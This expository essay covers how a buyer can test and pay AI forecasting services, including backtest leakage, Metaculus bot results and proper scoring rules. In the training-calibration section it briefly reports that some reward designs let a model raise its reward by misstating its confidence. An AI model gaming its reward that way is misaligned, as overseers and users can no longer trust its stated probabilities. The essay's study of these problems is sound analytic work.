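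In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein studied a simpler rule for two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. For each event, the buyer divides the probability that one forecaster gave to the actual outcome by the other's, then multiplies these ratios together. If a shipment is late, and the rival had given that a 60% chance while the first forecaster had given it 30%, the ratio is 2 in the rival's favour. After 20 shipments from the example, the rival would typically be ahead by about 240 to 1. They proved that, given enough events, this rule picks the informed forecaster with high probability unless the two make nearly the same forecasts almost every time. When their forecasts are that similar, the buyer loses little by choosing the wrong forecaster.

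Comparing two sellers can show which is better, but the better one may still be bad. It therefore helps to include free alternatives in the comparison, such as the average rate of late arrivals or, where one exists, the market price.

A buyer with several sellers may not need to find out which one is skilled. Olszewski and Peski cite a 1957 theorem by James Hannan, which shows that a buyer who receives forecasts from several sources can do as well in the long run as the best of them. The buyer can do this by giving each source a weight that shrinks as its errors mount. If the loss on each question lies between 0 and 1, then with N sources and n questions the buyer's total loss is at most √(n × ln(N)/2) more than if they had followed the best source from the start. For ten sources and 500 questions, that is 24, or about 0.05 per question. The buyer has to obtain all ten forecasts each time,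 which is more realistic when AI makes them for a few dollars than when each one takes a consultant a week.

### Why tests on past events mislead

A new AI company can produce a long record quickly by running its system on past events, but the answers may have been in the training data. If a language model was trained on text up to June, that text may include the result of a May election, and telling the model to answer as if it were still April does not guarantee that the result won't affect its answer.

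Suppose an unskilled model remembers the answers to 20% of the test questions and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. It scores 20% + 40% = 60% on the test, but it would be right only half the time on future questions, because it has no answers to remember. It still has the same 80% chance of passing the 153-question test as a seller who really is right 60% of the time. A longer test makes it more likely that the unskilled model passes, and with 616 questions it is almost certain to.

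Answers can also leak in through a search tool. Even a tool limited to old web pages may return an article that its publisher updated after the event. Crucible AI (2026), a small site that scores AI agents, reports 194 predictions its agents made in May 2026 about markets that had resolved between February and May. It flags all of them as made after the fact and warns that some agents may have seen the news in training.

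A buyer can ask a seller to report results separately for events before and after the end of the model's training data. A sharp drop in accuracy after that date suggests that the earlier results came from memorized outcomes rather than skill. The seller could misstate the date, but this doesn't matter for forecasts made before the outcome is known, because the model can't have memorized it.

### What live contests have found

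In *FutureEval*, Metaculus runs major AI models on most of its open questions and scores their forecasts as the outcomes become known. It also holds tournaments for bots built by outside developers, with a main contest every four months and a smaller one every two weeks. Professional human forecasters answer some of the same questions, so AI forecasts can be compared with theirs. A calibrated but ignorant forecaster would struggle to do well in that comparison.

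Metaculus scores a team of the ten best bots head-to-head against a team of professionals. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest scores, and Metaculus published uncertainty ranges for earlier seasons.

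| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The interval for summer 2026 follows from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, but it is less certain that they have caught up, because the summer results are also compatible with the professional team being five or six points better.

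A company cannot use this result as evidence of its own product's skill. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of the best ten, and four of the ten individual professionals beat every individual bot. Even a contest this large cannot rank similar products. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Eleven of its own bots used the same AI model with different search tools, and Metaculus found that the differences between their scores could be due to chance.

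The Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems compete directly, is smaller. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026. Alexander puts the number of questions at about fifty and stresses the role of luck. The formula for even-odds questions implies that fifty questions are enough to recognise a forecaster who is right about two-thirds of the time, but not one with a smaller edge. This is only a rough guide, because the Cup scores probabilities instead of counting right answers.

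One win matters less than the number of AI systems near the top. Preseen's system came third in the spring Cup, behind two people. AI systems held five of the top ten places in the interim standings of 20 August that de Neufville published. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that the best systems had probably drawn level with elite human forecasters on that separate benchmark. Luck is very unlikely to have produced all of these results.

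These contests mostly ask about public events such as elections and wars. Alexander notes that researchers still need to learn how much AI systems' success declines on less traditional questions. Questions about the importer's containers are very different from questions about a Nepali election, so a seller's rank in the Cup is a reason to test it on shipments but can't replace that test.

### What buyers do with an accuracy figure

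Buyers also have to make good use of the figures they get. Erlei and colleagues tested this in their simulated market with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

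Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers did not tell participants how many lemons there were, and replaced the systems after every decision so that nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. Those lemons resemble a product that does well on a benchmark and badly in use. A final group of 30 people, which faced nine lemons, also saw a label for data quality, which let them identify the good system with certainty. The other six groups had 50 people each.

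The table shows how many coins a participant could expect to gain or lose per decision by delegating it, compared with answering alone.

| What participants saw | 3 lemons in 10 | 6 lemons in 10 | 9 lemons in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 4.5 | −3 | −8.25 |
| Accuracy label | 8.79 | 3 | −4.875 |
| Accuracy and data quality | not tested | not tested | 12 |

The columns assume different earnings for a participant acting alone. The values for six lemons fit 16.5 coins per decision, the figure Erlei and colleagues state. Those for nine lemons fit 15, and those for three fit a figure between the two. Using either 15 or 16.5 throughout would not turn any gain into a loss or any loss into a gain, so the best choice stays the same.

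A high accuracy label is much weaker evidence of quality when the market has many lemons. With three lemons, eight systems have a high label and seven of those are good. With nine lemons, four have a high label and only one is good, so even the systems with a high label are not worth using. A buyer who sees an impressive benchmark score needs to know how many poor products could get the same score.

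Participants who saw only names learned little from experience. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. The accuracy labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. Over ten decisions, the labels raised earnings by about 36 coins with three lemons and 24 with six. With nine, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. In the nine-lemon market, people who saw names only or accuracy labels still delegated about a third of their decisions, though they could expect to lose by doing so.

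The participants who could identify the good system with certainty delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it. This cost them 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected to earn by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. The group was small and the stakes were tiny, so a business with more money at risk may behave differently. If businesses also delegate too little, a skilled seller with a trustworthy record will win less business than its accuracy would justify, and will have less reason to pay for that record.

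## How do proper scoring rules pay for honest probabilities?

A track record covers the forecasts a seller made before it had the contract. Once the importer signs, how it pays also affects the forecasts. A fixed fee gives the seller no reason to take care, and the obvious way to pay for accuracy is not much better because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose the importer pays $1 times the probability the seller gave to the actual outcome. A seller who thinks a shipment is 70% likely to be late and reports 70% earns 70 cents if it is late and 30 cents if it is not, or 58 cents on average. If the seller reports 100% instead, it earns 70 cents on average. As Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, this kind of payment pushes every forecast to 0% or 100%.

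A proper scoring rule removes that temptation by paying the seller after the outcome is known, using a formula that gives the highest expected pay for stating one's true belief. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which pays $1 minus the Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome). A seller that states a probability q of a late arrival receives 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the shipment is late and 1 − q² dollars if it is on time. The table shows the expected pay for a seller that believes the probability of a late arrival is 70%.

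| Stated probability | Pay if late | Pay if on time | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

If the seller believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected pay is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The report affects only the last term, so expected pay is highest when q equals p.

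The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the seller gave to the actual outcome, usually on top of a fixed fee because the logarithm is negative. It penalizes misplaced certainty far more than the quadratic rule, under which a seller earns nothing at worst. A seller paid by the logarithmic rule who says 99% and is wrong loses 4.6 times the unit of payment, and one who says 100% and is wrong owes an infinite amount.

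### Why every proper rule comes from a curve

John McCarthy described all the proper scoring rules in 1956 without giving a proof, and Leonard Savage worked out the theory at length in 1971. Border's *Convexity and incentive design* gives a short proof, which needs only a graph for yes-or-no events.

On a graph of the seller's expected pay against its true belief p that the shipment will be late, each possible report is a straight line. Under the quadratic rule, the line for a report of 70% rises from 51 cents at p = 0, where the seller is certain the shipment will be on time, to 91 cents at p = 1, where it is certain the shipment will be late. A seller with belief p does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at p. These highest points form a curve, G(p), which shows the most that a seller with each belief can expect to earn. G is convex because the upper edge of a set of straight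 lines never bends downward. If the rule is proper, the line for 70% is the highest one at p = 0.7, so it touches the curve there. Since it never rises above the curve, it is a tangent.

The same reasoning works in the other direction. Start with any convex curve G. When the seller reports q, draw the tangent at q and read the two payments off its ends:

pay if the event happens = G(q) + (1 − q) × G′(q)

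pay if it does not happen = G(q) − q × G′(q)

where G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. A seller who believes p but reports q expects the height of that tangent at p. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so this is at most G(p), which is what the seller would have earned by being honest. If the curve has no straight stretches, every dishonest report earns strictly less.

For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p + p². At p = 0.7, the curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4, so the tangent's value is 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.91 at p = 1 and 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.51 at p = 0, as in the table.

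### Fitting the rule to the buyer's decision

Any convex curve gives a proper scoring rule, so a buyer can use the curve that shows what a forecast is worth to its own business. Braverman and Oshri point out in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (2018) that this curve is always convex. The expected payoff of each action the buyer could take is a straight line when plotted against the forecast probability, and the buyer picks the action whose line is highest at that probability.

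As before, a late shipment costs the importer $10,000, a backup order that prevents the loss costs $4,000, and without a forecast the importer does not order a backup. If the importer learns that the chance of a late shipment is p, ordering a backup saves it 10,000p − 4,000 dollars on average, which is positive when p is above 40%. Its value curve is flat at zero up to 40%, then rises in a straight line to $6,000 at 100%.

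The tangents to this curve give a simple contract. A seller who states less than 40% receives nothing either way. A seller who states more than 40% receives $6,000 if the shipment is late and owes $4,000 if it is on time, which is exactly what the importer gains or loses by following the advice. The forecaster described earlier, who flagged 30 shipments in 100 and was right about 21, would earn 21 × $6,000 − 9 × $4,000 = $90,000, or $900 per shipment, which is the full value of the advice. To keep some of that value, the importer can scale both amounts to a fifth. An honest report is still the seller's best choice, because scaling all the payments equally does not change which report is best.

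Under this contract, forecasts of 50% and 90% earn the seller the same payment, since the importer would order a backup either way. A buyer who faces many different decisions needs payments that distinguish more finely between probabilities. If the price of a backup were equally likely to be anything from zero to $10,000, averaging the contracts for all those prices would give the quadratic rule, apart from a fixed amount for each outcome, which the seller's forecast does not affect. The quadratic rule therefore suits a buyer who does not know in advance which probabilities will matter. All of this assumes that the importer's order does not affect when the ship arrives, because advice that changes the outcome is harder to score.

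### Paying for improvement over a baseline

Under the plain quadratic rule, the buyer pays mostly for what it already knows. A seller who says "30%" for every shipment expects to earn 79 cents per shipment. A well-informed seller who correctly gives half the shipments 60% and the other half 0% expects 88 cents, so its knowledge earns it only 9 cents more.

The importer can instead pay the seller's score minus the score of a baseline forecast of 30%. A seller who repeats the baseline then earns nothing, while the informed seller earns 9 cents on average. Honest forecasts still maximize the seller's expected pay, because the seller cannot affect the amount subtracted. But the informed seller will sometimes owe money, for example 27 cents if it forecasts a 60% chance of delay and the shipment arrives on time.

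A seller can easily beat a stale baseline. If late arrivals rise to 40% while the baseline stays at 30%, the seller can collect a cent per shipment just for noticing the change. For AI advice, a better baseline would be the forecast of a cheap general-purpose model, so that a company that resells that model's answers earns nothing.

Under Robin Hanson's 2003 market scoring rules, as Neyman describes them, experts report in turn, and each earns their own score minus the previous expert's. The scores in between cancel out, so the buyer pays only for the improvement in score from the first forecast to the last, however many experts take part.

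### Paying enough for research

A seller who would report honestly may still not do the research. Its gain from research is the average value of G at the beliefs it might end up with, minus the value of G at the belief it started with. Under the quadratic rule, the informed seller gains 0.09 of the unit of payment from research. If the research costs $20 per shipment, the unit has to be at least $222. At that minimum, with the baseline subtracted, the importer pays an average of $20 per shipment.

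Under the logarithmic rule, the unit of payment acts as a price for information, as the LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* explains. The informed seller's research provides about 0.4 bits per shipment, so a price of $50 per bit would just about cover the $20 cost.

The shape of the curve matters as well as its scale. A seller earns nothing extra from research that only moves its belief along a straight stretch of the curve. Under the importer's own value curve, for example, the seller gains nothing by learning that a 30% chance is really 35%. This is appropriate, because the importer would not order a backup in either case.

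Many sellers will refuse a contract under which they might owe money, and most buyers have a budget. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) found the rule that gives the strongest incentive for research when every payment has to lie between zero and a cap. The best curve is V-shaped, with its point at the seller's initial belief. For the importer, this means one pair of payments for reports above 30% and another for reports below.

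| | Quadratic rule | V-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cap needed to cover $20 of research | $222 | $93 |
| Report above 30%, shipment late | Depends on report | $93 |
| Report below 30%, shipment on time | Depends on report | $40 |
| Average pay of the informed seller | $196 | $48 |
| Average pay of a seller who always says 30% | $176 | $28 |

A wrong report under the V-shaped rule earns nothing. Both rules make the research just worth doing, but the V-shaped rule costs the importer a quarter as much. However, it gives the seller no reason to distinguish 35% from 90%, which matters because the importer orders backups only above 40%. Li and colleagues note that adding a very small amount of a stricter rule restores the incentive to be exact at almost no cost.

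The V-shaped rule also requires the buyer to know the starting belief. A buyer who doesn't know it can reasonably fall back on the quadratic rule. Where the best rule would give an incentive of c (as a share of the cap), the quadratic rule gives at least c², and no rule chosen without knowing the starting belief can guarantee more than 32c². Another rule might therefore improve on the quadratic rule's guarantee, but by a factor of at most 32.

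When the same research covers several questions, splitting the budget among them weakens the incentive to do it. Suppose a seller can research ten shipments together. Each is as likely to be late as on time, and for each one the research has a 10% chance of revealing which it will be. With a tenth of the budget on each shipment, doing the research raises the seller's expected pay by 5% of the budget. If the seller can instead do the research and then choose one shipment to be paid on, the gain is about 33%, because there is a 65% chance that it has learned the outcome of at least one. Li and colleagues show that letting the seller choose this way always provides at least an eighth of the best possible incentive.

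For a quantity such as days of delay, the best contract may be a simple all-or-nothing payment. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (2024) finds that in many settings a buyer with a fixed budget gets the most precise estimate by paying the whole budget if the estimate is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

A buyer rarely knows what research costs the seller. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for learning the best scoring rule over repeated rounds without knowing that cost. The buyer's average shortfall per round, compared with using the best rule from the start, shrinks with the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The method assumes that the buyer can see how much effort the seller made, which a customer of an AI company usually cannot.

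In *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers*, Yoder (2022) found that a buyer who does not know a researcher's costs loses nothing by paying for results instead of methods, as long as the researcher cannot falsify or hide the results. Yoder excludes cases where the meaning of a result depends on how the researcher built the model, such as a proprietary model for assessing credit risk. A bare probability from an AI adviser has the same problem, so Yoder's finding gives the importer little reassurance.

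### An auction among experts

Braverman and Oshri make the experts compete, so the buyer does not need to know anyone's costs. The buyer publishes its value curve and offers to pay the winner according to it, which gives the winner the full value of its advice. Each expert bids a fee for this contract. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose one company can spend $100 to produce forecasts worth $900 per shipment to the importer, and another can spend $50 to produce forecasts worth $700. The first can bid up to $800 without expecting a loss, and the second up to $650. The first wins, pays $650, earns $900, spends $100 and keeps $150. The importer passes on the whole $900 but collects the $650 fee, which is what it would have gained by employing the second company's experts itself, at cost. Each company does best to bid its true limit whatever the others do, because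 its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, which is the runner-up's bid. A company that knows nothing expects to earn nothing from the curve, so it should bid zero.

The auction hires only one expert, though combining several forecasts might be better. It also assumes that everyone starts from the same belief and that the winner can pay. Braverman and Oshri illustrate the problem with assuming the winner can pay using an expert who is 90% sure that an event will happen. One contract pays the expert $1,000 if it happens and costs the expert $8,000 if it does not. Another pays $889,000 or costs $8 million. Both are worth $100 on average, but few experts could pay $8 million if they lost.

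### Capped losses, small stakes and cautious sellers

If the importer limits what the seller can lose, the seller can profit from warnings that lose the importer money. Suppose the importer keeps the $6,000 reward for a correct warning but cuts the charge for a false alarm from $4,000 to $1,000. The seller then gains by giving a warning whenever the chance of a late arrival is above one in seven. A seller who knows only the 30% average will warn about every shipment and earn $1,100 each time on average, while the importer loses an average of $1,000 per shipment on unnecessary backups, before paying the seller. Braverman and Oshri prove that a smooth value curve has only one honest contract whose expected pay matches it, so changing individual payments makes the contract either dishonest or no longer matched to the curve.

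Shrinking every payment by the same proportion works better. At a quarter of the original scale, a correct warning pays $1,500 and a false alarm costs $1,000, so the seller still warns only when its probability is above 40%. The seller now earns $225 per shipment from its knowledge instead of $900, so research is still worthwhile if it costs less than $225 per shipment. The buyer can also refuse extreme reports. Under the logarithmic rule, accepting only reports between 1% and 99% limits the seller's loss to 4.6 units.

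Another weakness is that small errors cost the seller very little. Under a quadratic rule with a $100 unit, saying 65% when the truth is 70% costs 25 cents on average, so no seller would spend a dollar to correct the error. A buyer can raise the stakes or choose a rule that penalizes errors more heavily where precision matters. The reinsurer described earlier needed to distinguish a 1% chance of war from a 3% chance. Under the quadratic rule, saying 1% when the truth is 3% costs only about a sixth as much as saying 65% when the truth is 70%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first error costs more than twice as much as the second, so that rule is the better choice for rare events.

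Proper rules also rely on the seller caring only about its average pay. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid by a quadratic rule with a unit of 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25 at the analyst's odds. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. A cautious enough analyst will prefer that, so caution pulls reports towards 50%.

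If the buyer knows how much the seller dislikes risk, it can adjust the payments to compensate. If not, it can pay in lottery tickets, with the score setting the chance of winning a fixed prize. A seller who believes an event is 70% likely then has a 79% chance of winning if it reports 70% and a 75% chance if it reports 50%. It prefers the better chance however cautious it is. Braverman and Oshri cite experiments by Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui in which this method produced better probabilities than the quadratic rule. Liu and Saona show that without some randomness of this kind, a rule that works for every degree of caution can reveal only whether an event is more likely than not.

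Caution can strengthen or weaken a seller's incentive to do research. In one of Liu and Saona's examples, a seller indifferent to risk would pay up to 0.25 of the maximum payment for information, a mildly cautious seller would pay up to 0.263, and an extremely cautious seller would pay almost nothing.

For an AI company with many customers, caution is probably a minor problem. Luck typically changes the total pay under the quadratic rule by only about 1% over 500 independent forecasts made with 70% confidence. But one strike that delays hundreds of containers could cost the company a lot.

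### When an AI system should decline to answer

Much AI advice consists of answers instead of probabilities, and the usual way of grading answers encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can only help. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) times the reward for a right one. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

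p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs three times what a right one earns. With t at 90%, it costs nine times as much. The importer's contract is a case of the same formula: its threshold is 40%, and $4,000 is two-thirds of $6,000.

AI models may also have learned to guess during training. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that the usual way of training them to reason rewards only right answers, which encourages them to guess when they are unsure.

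Suppose two systems each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, the first system gets 24 wrong, the second gets 4 wrong, and both decline the rest. At $1 per right answer, both earn $60. With a $3 penalty for each wrong answer, the first loses $12 and the second earns $48. A buyer who can easily check answers may prefer the first system, but a buyer who acts on them without checking needs the penalty, or a system that already answers as if wrong answers were penalized.

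### Training models with proper scores

Developers can apply the same rules while training a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and a program adjusts the model to make higher-reward answers more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the reward.

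The Brier score alone would be a poor reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. When the reward for correctness is added, an answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average if the model states its true confidence, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that confidence honestly. The logarithmic rule would not work in place of the Brier score because its penalties are unlimited. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average, so the model would do better by giving the absurd answer, which scores 0.

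Damani and colleagues tested the method on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the error was 0.37 with standard training and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

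The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on the passages had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after standard training and 0.40 before any of this training. Its confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average, so an importer should check a model's calibration on shipments even if its developer trained it this way. A separate model trained only to judge the answers did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the familiar questions and 0.24 on the others, but this approach requires running two models.

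*SanSi* (2026) tries another version. Its model receives 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave that answer, which on average trains it towards a better Brier score. In three runs its calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary training on the correct answers. Its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 0.3 points higher. The gain is small. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when developers know the correct answers, they can apply a scoring rule directly and get the same result with less noise. Reinforcement learning is more useful when developers learn only whether the chosen answer was right.

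*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some combinations of rewards for correctness and confidence let a model raise its reward by misstating its confidence, and that this happens on practical datasets. Even if the model reports its confidence honestly, the company selling its advice can alter the probabilities before passing them on.

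### The honest seller who knows nothing

A proper scoring rule does not by itself keep unskilled sellers out. A seller who says "30%" for every shipment is honest if it knows only the average. If payments can't fall below zero and are scaled to cover $20 of research, that seller collects $176 per shipment under the quadratic rule and $28 under the V-shaped one. Subtracting the baseline reduces these payments to zero, but a seller with no costs can still sign the contract, repeat the baseline and wait for it to go out of date. To deter that seller, the importer has to make signing the contract costly for anyone who knows nothing, as the fee in Braverman and Oshri's auction does.

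## Can a contract attract skilled sellers and turn unskilled ones away?

A signing fee makes the contract costly for a seller who knows nothing, but it may also deter a skilled seller who expects to earn little from the shipment. The importer wants a contract that skilled sellers accept and unskilled sellers refuse, which economists call a screening contract. Similarly, careful drivers are more willing than reckless ones to take a cheap insurance policy with a large excess, so insurers can learn how risky drivers are from the policies they choose.

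Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) proved in *Contracts and uncertainty* that a contract for forecasts cannot turn unskilled sellers away if it satisfies every skilled seller's participation constraint, meaning that each expects at least as much from signing as from refusing. If a contract meets this constraint whatever probability a skilled seller knows, a seller who knows nothing can safely sign too.

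### How a coin toss beats the contract

Olszewski and Sandroni's first example is a contract for a single yes-or-no event, such as a late shipment. The seller states a probability p that the event will happen. With the small constant in their formula (δ) set at 0.1, the payments in dollars are:

| Stated probability | Pay if late | Pay if on time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | (1 − p)² − 1.4 | p² + 1.1 |
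| 50% or more | (1 − p)² + 1.1 | p² − 1.4 |

In effect, the seller bets on the outcome it considers more likely. It gains at least $1.10 if it is right and loses at least 40 cents if it is wrong. A skilled seller that knows and states the true probability always expects a profit. That expected profit is smallest when the true probability is 50%, where the seller is equally likely to gain $1.35 or lose $1.15, an average gain of 10 cents.

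An unskilled seller who fears the worst can still expect a profit by tossing a coin and stating 0% on heads and 100% on tails. Any single probability it states loses money under one of the two outcomes, but the coin toss gives it a positive average under both. If the shipment is late, it loses 40 cents on heads and gains $1.10 on tails, for an average gain of 35 cents. If the shipment is on time, the two payoffs swap and the average is the same. The seller knows nothing about the shipment, yet it expects to earn more than an honest skilled seller who states 50%.

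For every contract that all skilled sellers would sign, there is a lottery of this kind. The proof uses a game between the seller and Nature, in which Nature picks the true probability and tries to make the seller lose. If the seller moves second, after seeing Nature's choice, it can state the true probability, as an honest skilled seller would. By assumption, a skilled seller gains at every probability, say by at least 10 cents, so a seller who moves second also gains at least 10 cents whatever Nature picks.

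Now suppose the seller moves first and chooses a lottery over reports instead of a single report. Its expected gain is an average over the reports in the lottery and over the two outcomes, so it is linear in the lottery's odds and in Nature's probability. By the minimax theorem, a player who can randomise loses nothing by moving first in a game with this property. (John von Neumann proved the original theorem in 1928, and Olszewski and Sandroni use a 1953 version by Ky Fan.) The seller therefore has a lottery that guarantees an expected gain of 10 cents, or as close to that as it likes, whatever probability Nature picks. Nature could pick 0% or 100%, so the guarantee holds whether the shipment is late or on time. The seller's only remaining risk comes from its own lottery, whose odds it knows.

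If a contract rewards honesty and every skilled seller at least breaks even, the curve G(p) of expected pay never falls below zero. Where the curve's lowest point lies between 0% and 100%, the tangent there is flat, so reporting that probability pays the same amount under both outcomes, and that amount isn't negative. Under the quadratic rule with a unit of $1, this report is 50%, which pays 75 cents either way. If the importer charges 75 cents to sign, a seller who says 50% gets its money back. A charge of 80 cents would turn that seller away, along with every skilled seller who correctly puts the chance of a late arrival between about 28% and 72%.

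### What the result assumes

Olszewski and Sandroni's result holds even though their assumptions favor the buyer. They assume that the skilled seller always tells the truth, that the buyer will pay large amounts, and that the unskilled seller signs only if it expects to gain even in the worst case. Real unskilled sellers are probably bolder, and so harder to deter. The proof does require skilled sellers to gain by some minimum margin. They derive this margin from two mild assumptions, that even a skilled seller is slightly unsure of the probability and that making a payment always costs it at least some small amount.

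A longer contract doesn't help either. In a second version of the model, the seller announces at the start how likely every sequence of future outcomes is, and money changes hands as the outcomes arrive. The same conclusion holds if payments are capped, as they must be when the seller has limited liability.

This result is compatible with the earlier calculation that 153 questions are usually enough to tell a seller who is right 60% of the time from a coin-flipper. An accuracy test fails an honest, perfectly informed seller if nobody could have predicted the events, whereas Olszewski and Sandroni's contract has to be acceptable to that seller. Their proof relies mainly on this requirement that the contract suit skilled sellers whatever they believe. As Olszewski and Peski point out, such a contract has to be profitable even for a seller whose forecasts would leave the buyer's decisions unchanged.

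The proof also assumes that skill is knowledge the seller already has when it signs, and that the seller's pay depends only on its own report and the outcome. Later papers have avoided the proof's conclusion by dropping one or another of these conditions.

### Letting some skilled sellers go

Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) argue in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* that knowing the true probability does not make someone a valuable expert. They show that a buyer can screen out the uninformed if it wants only experts who would improve its decisions, under certain conditions on what an informed expert might believe.

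Suppose every skilled seller is like the informed one described earlier, who gives each shipment either a 60% or a 0% chance of delay. The importer pays $1 per unit of improvement over the 30% baseline and charges 5 cents to sign. A skilled seller expects to earn 9 cents from either forecast, or 4 cents after the charge. An unskilled seller who knows only the average cannot expect to beat the baseline, so it would lose the 5 cents.

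The contract works because the unskilled seller's belief, 30%, is an average of the skilled seller's possible beliefs but not one of them. A skilled seller that also believed 30% would refuse the contract too. The importer may not mind losing such sellers. With a charge of 1 cent, the skilled sellers who refuse are those whose probability lies between 20% and 40%, and because the importer orders backups only above 40%, their advice would not have changed the importer's decision.

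The weak point is the assumption that an unskilled seller knows what the buyer knows and has no other beliefs about the shipment. A seller with a baseless hunch that the shipment is 70% likely to be late expects to beat the baseline by 16 cents, so it signs the contract.

*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009) describes a test for a buyer who starts with her own beliefs about how likely each possible process is. According to those beliefs, the test will very probably tell an informed expert from an uninformed one. It wrongly rejects some informed experts, but only those who know something she would quickly have learned by herself.

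*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test that requires the expert to name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. A shipping forecaster might promise that after 200 arrivals it will predict the share of late ones among the next 1,000 to within a few points. An uninformed expert cannot cheat this test. The test works only for processes that are learnable from data, as in standard statistical models, and the paper shows that no such test exists without a restriction of this kind.

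### Skill as the ability to find out

A good forecaster may know no more than anyone else when first asked a question. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) treats skill as the ability to acquire information after signing the contract. It cites a study of geopolitical forecasting tournaments by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, in which people who revised their forecasts more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time, although their first forecasts were no better than other people's.

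Whitmeyer and Zhang motivate their paper with a clinical trial. Two advisers are equally uncertain about its outcome, but only one knows how to design and read a pilot study. Their numerical example fits this case well. The trial has a 75% chance of success on one account of how the drug works and a 25% chance on the other, and the pilot study points to the correct account three times out of four.

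The contract pays the seller 45 (in thousands of dollars, say) for signing. The seller names the outcome it considers least likely and pays a penalty of 100 if that outcome occurs. An unskilled seller who finds the two accounts equally plausible considers success and failure equally likely. Its expected penalty is therefore 50, and it refuses to sign because it expects to lose 5 (45 − 50 = −5).

A skilled seller with the same belief can run the study first. If the study favours the first account, that account becomes 75% likely to be correct, and the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%. The seller names failure, so it pays the penalty with probability 37.5% and expects to gain 45 − 37.5 = 7.5. Its expected gain is the same if the study favours the other account, so it signs if the study costs less than 7.5.

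| Seller | Chance of paying the penalty | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, at even odds | 50% | −5 |
| Skilled, after the pilot study | 37.5% | +7.5, minus the cost of the study |
| Unskilled, certain of one account | 25% | +20 |

The problem is in the last row, where a seller who is certain of one account without good reason thinks it has only a 25% chance of paying the penalty and expects to make 20. An unskilled seller refuses this contract only if it puts the chance of success between 45% and 55%.

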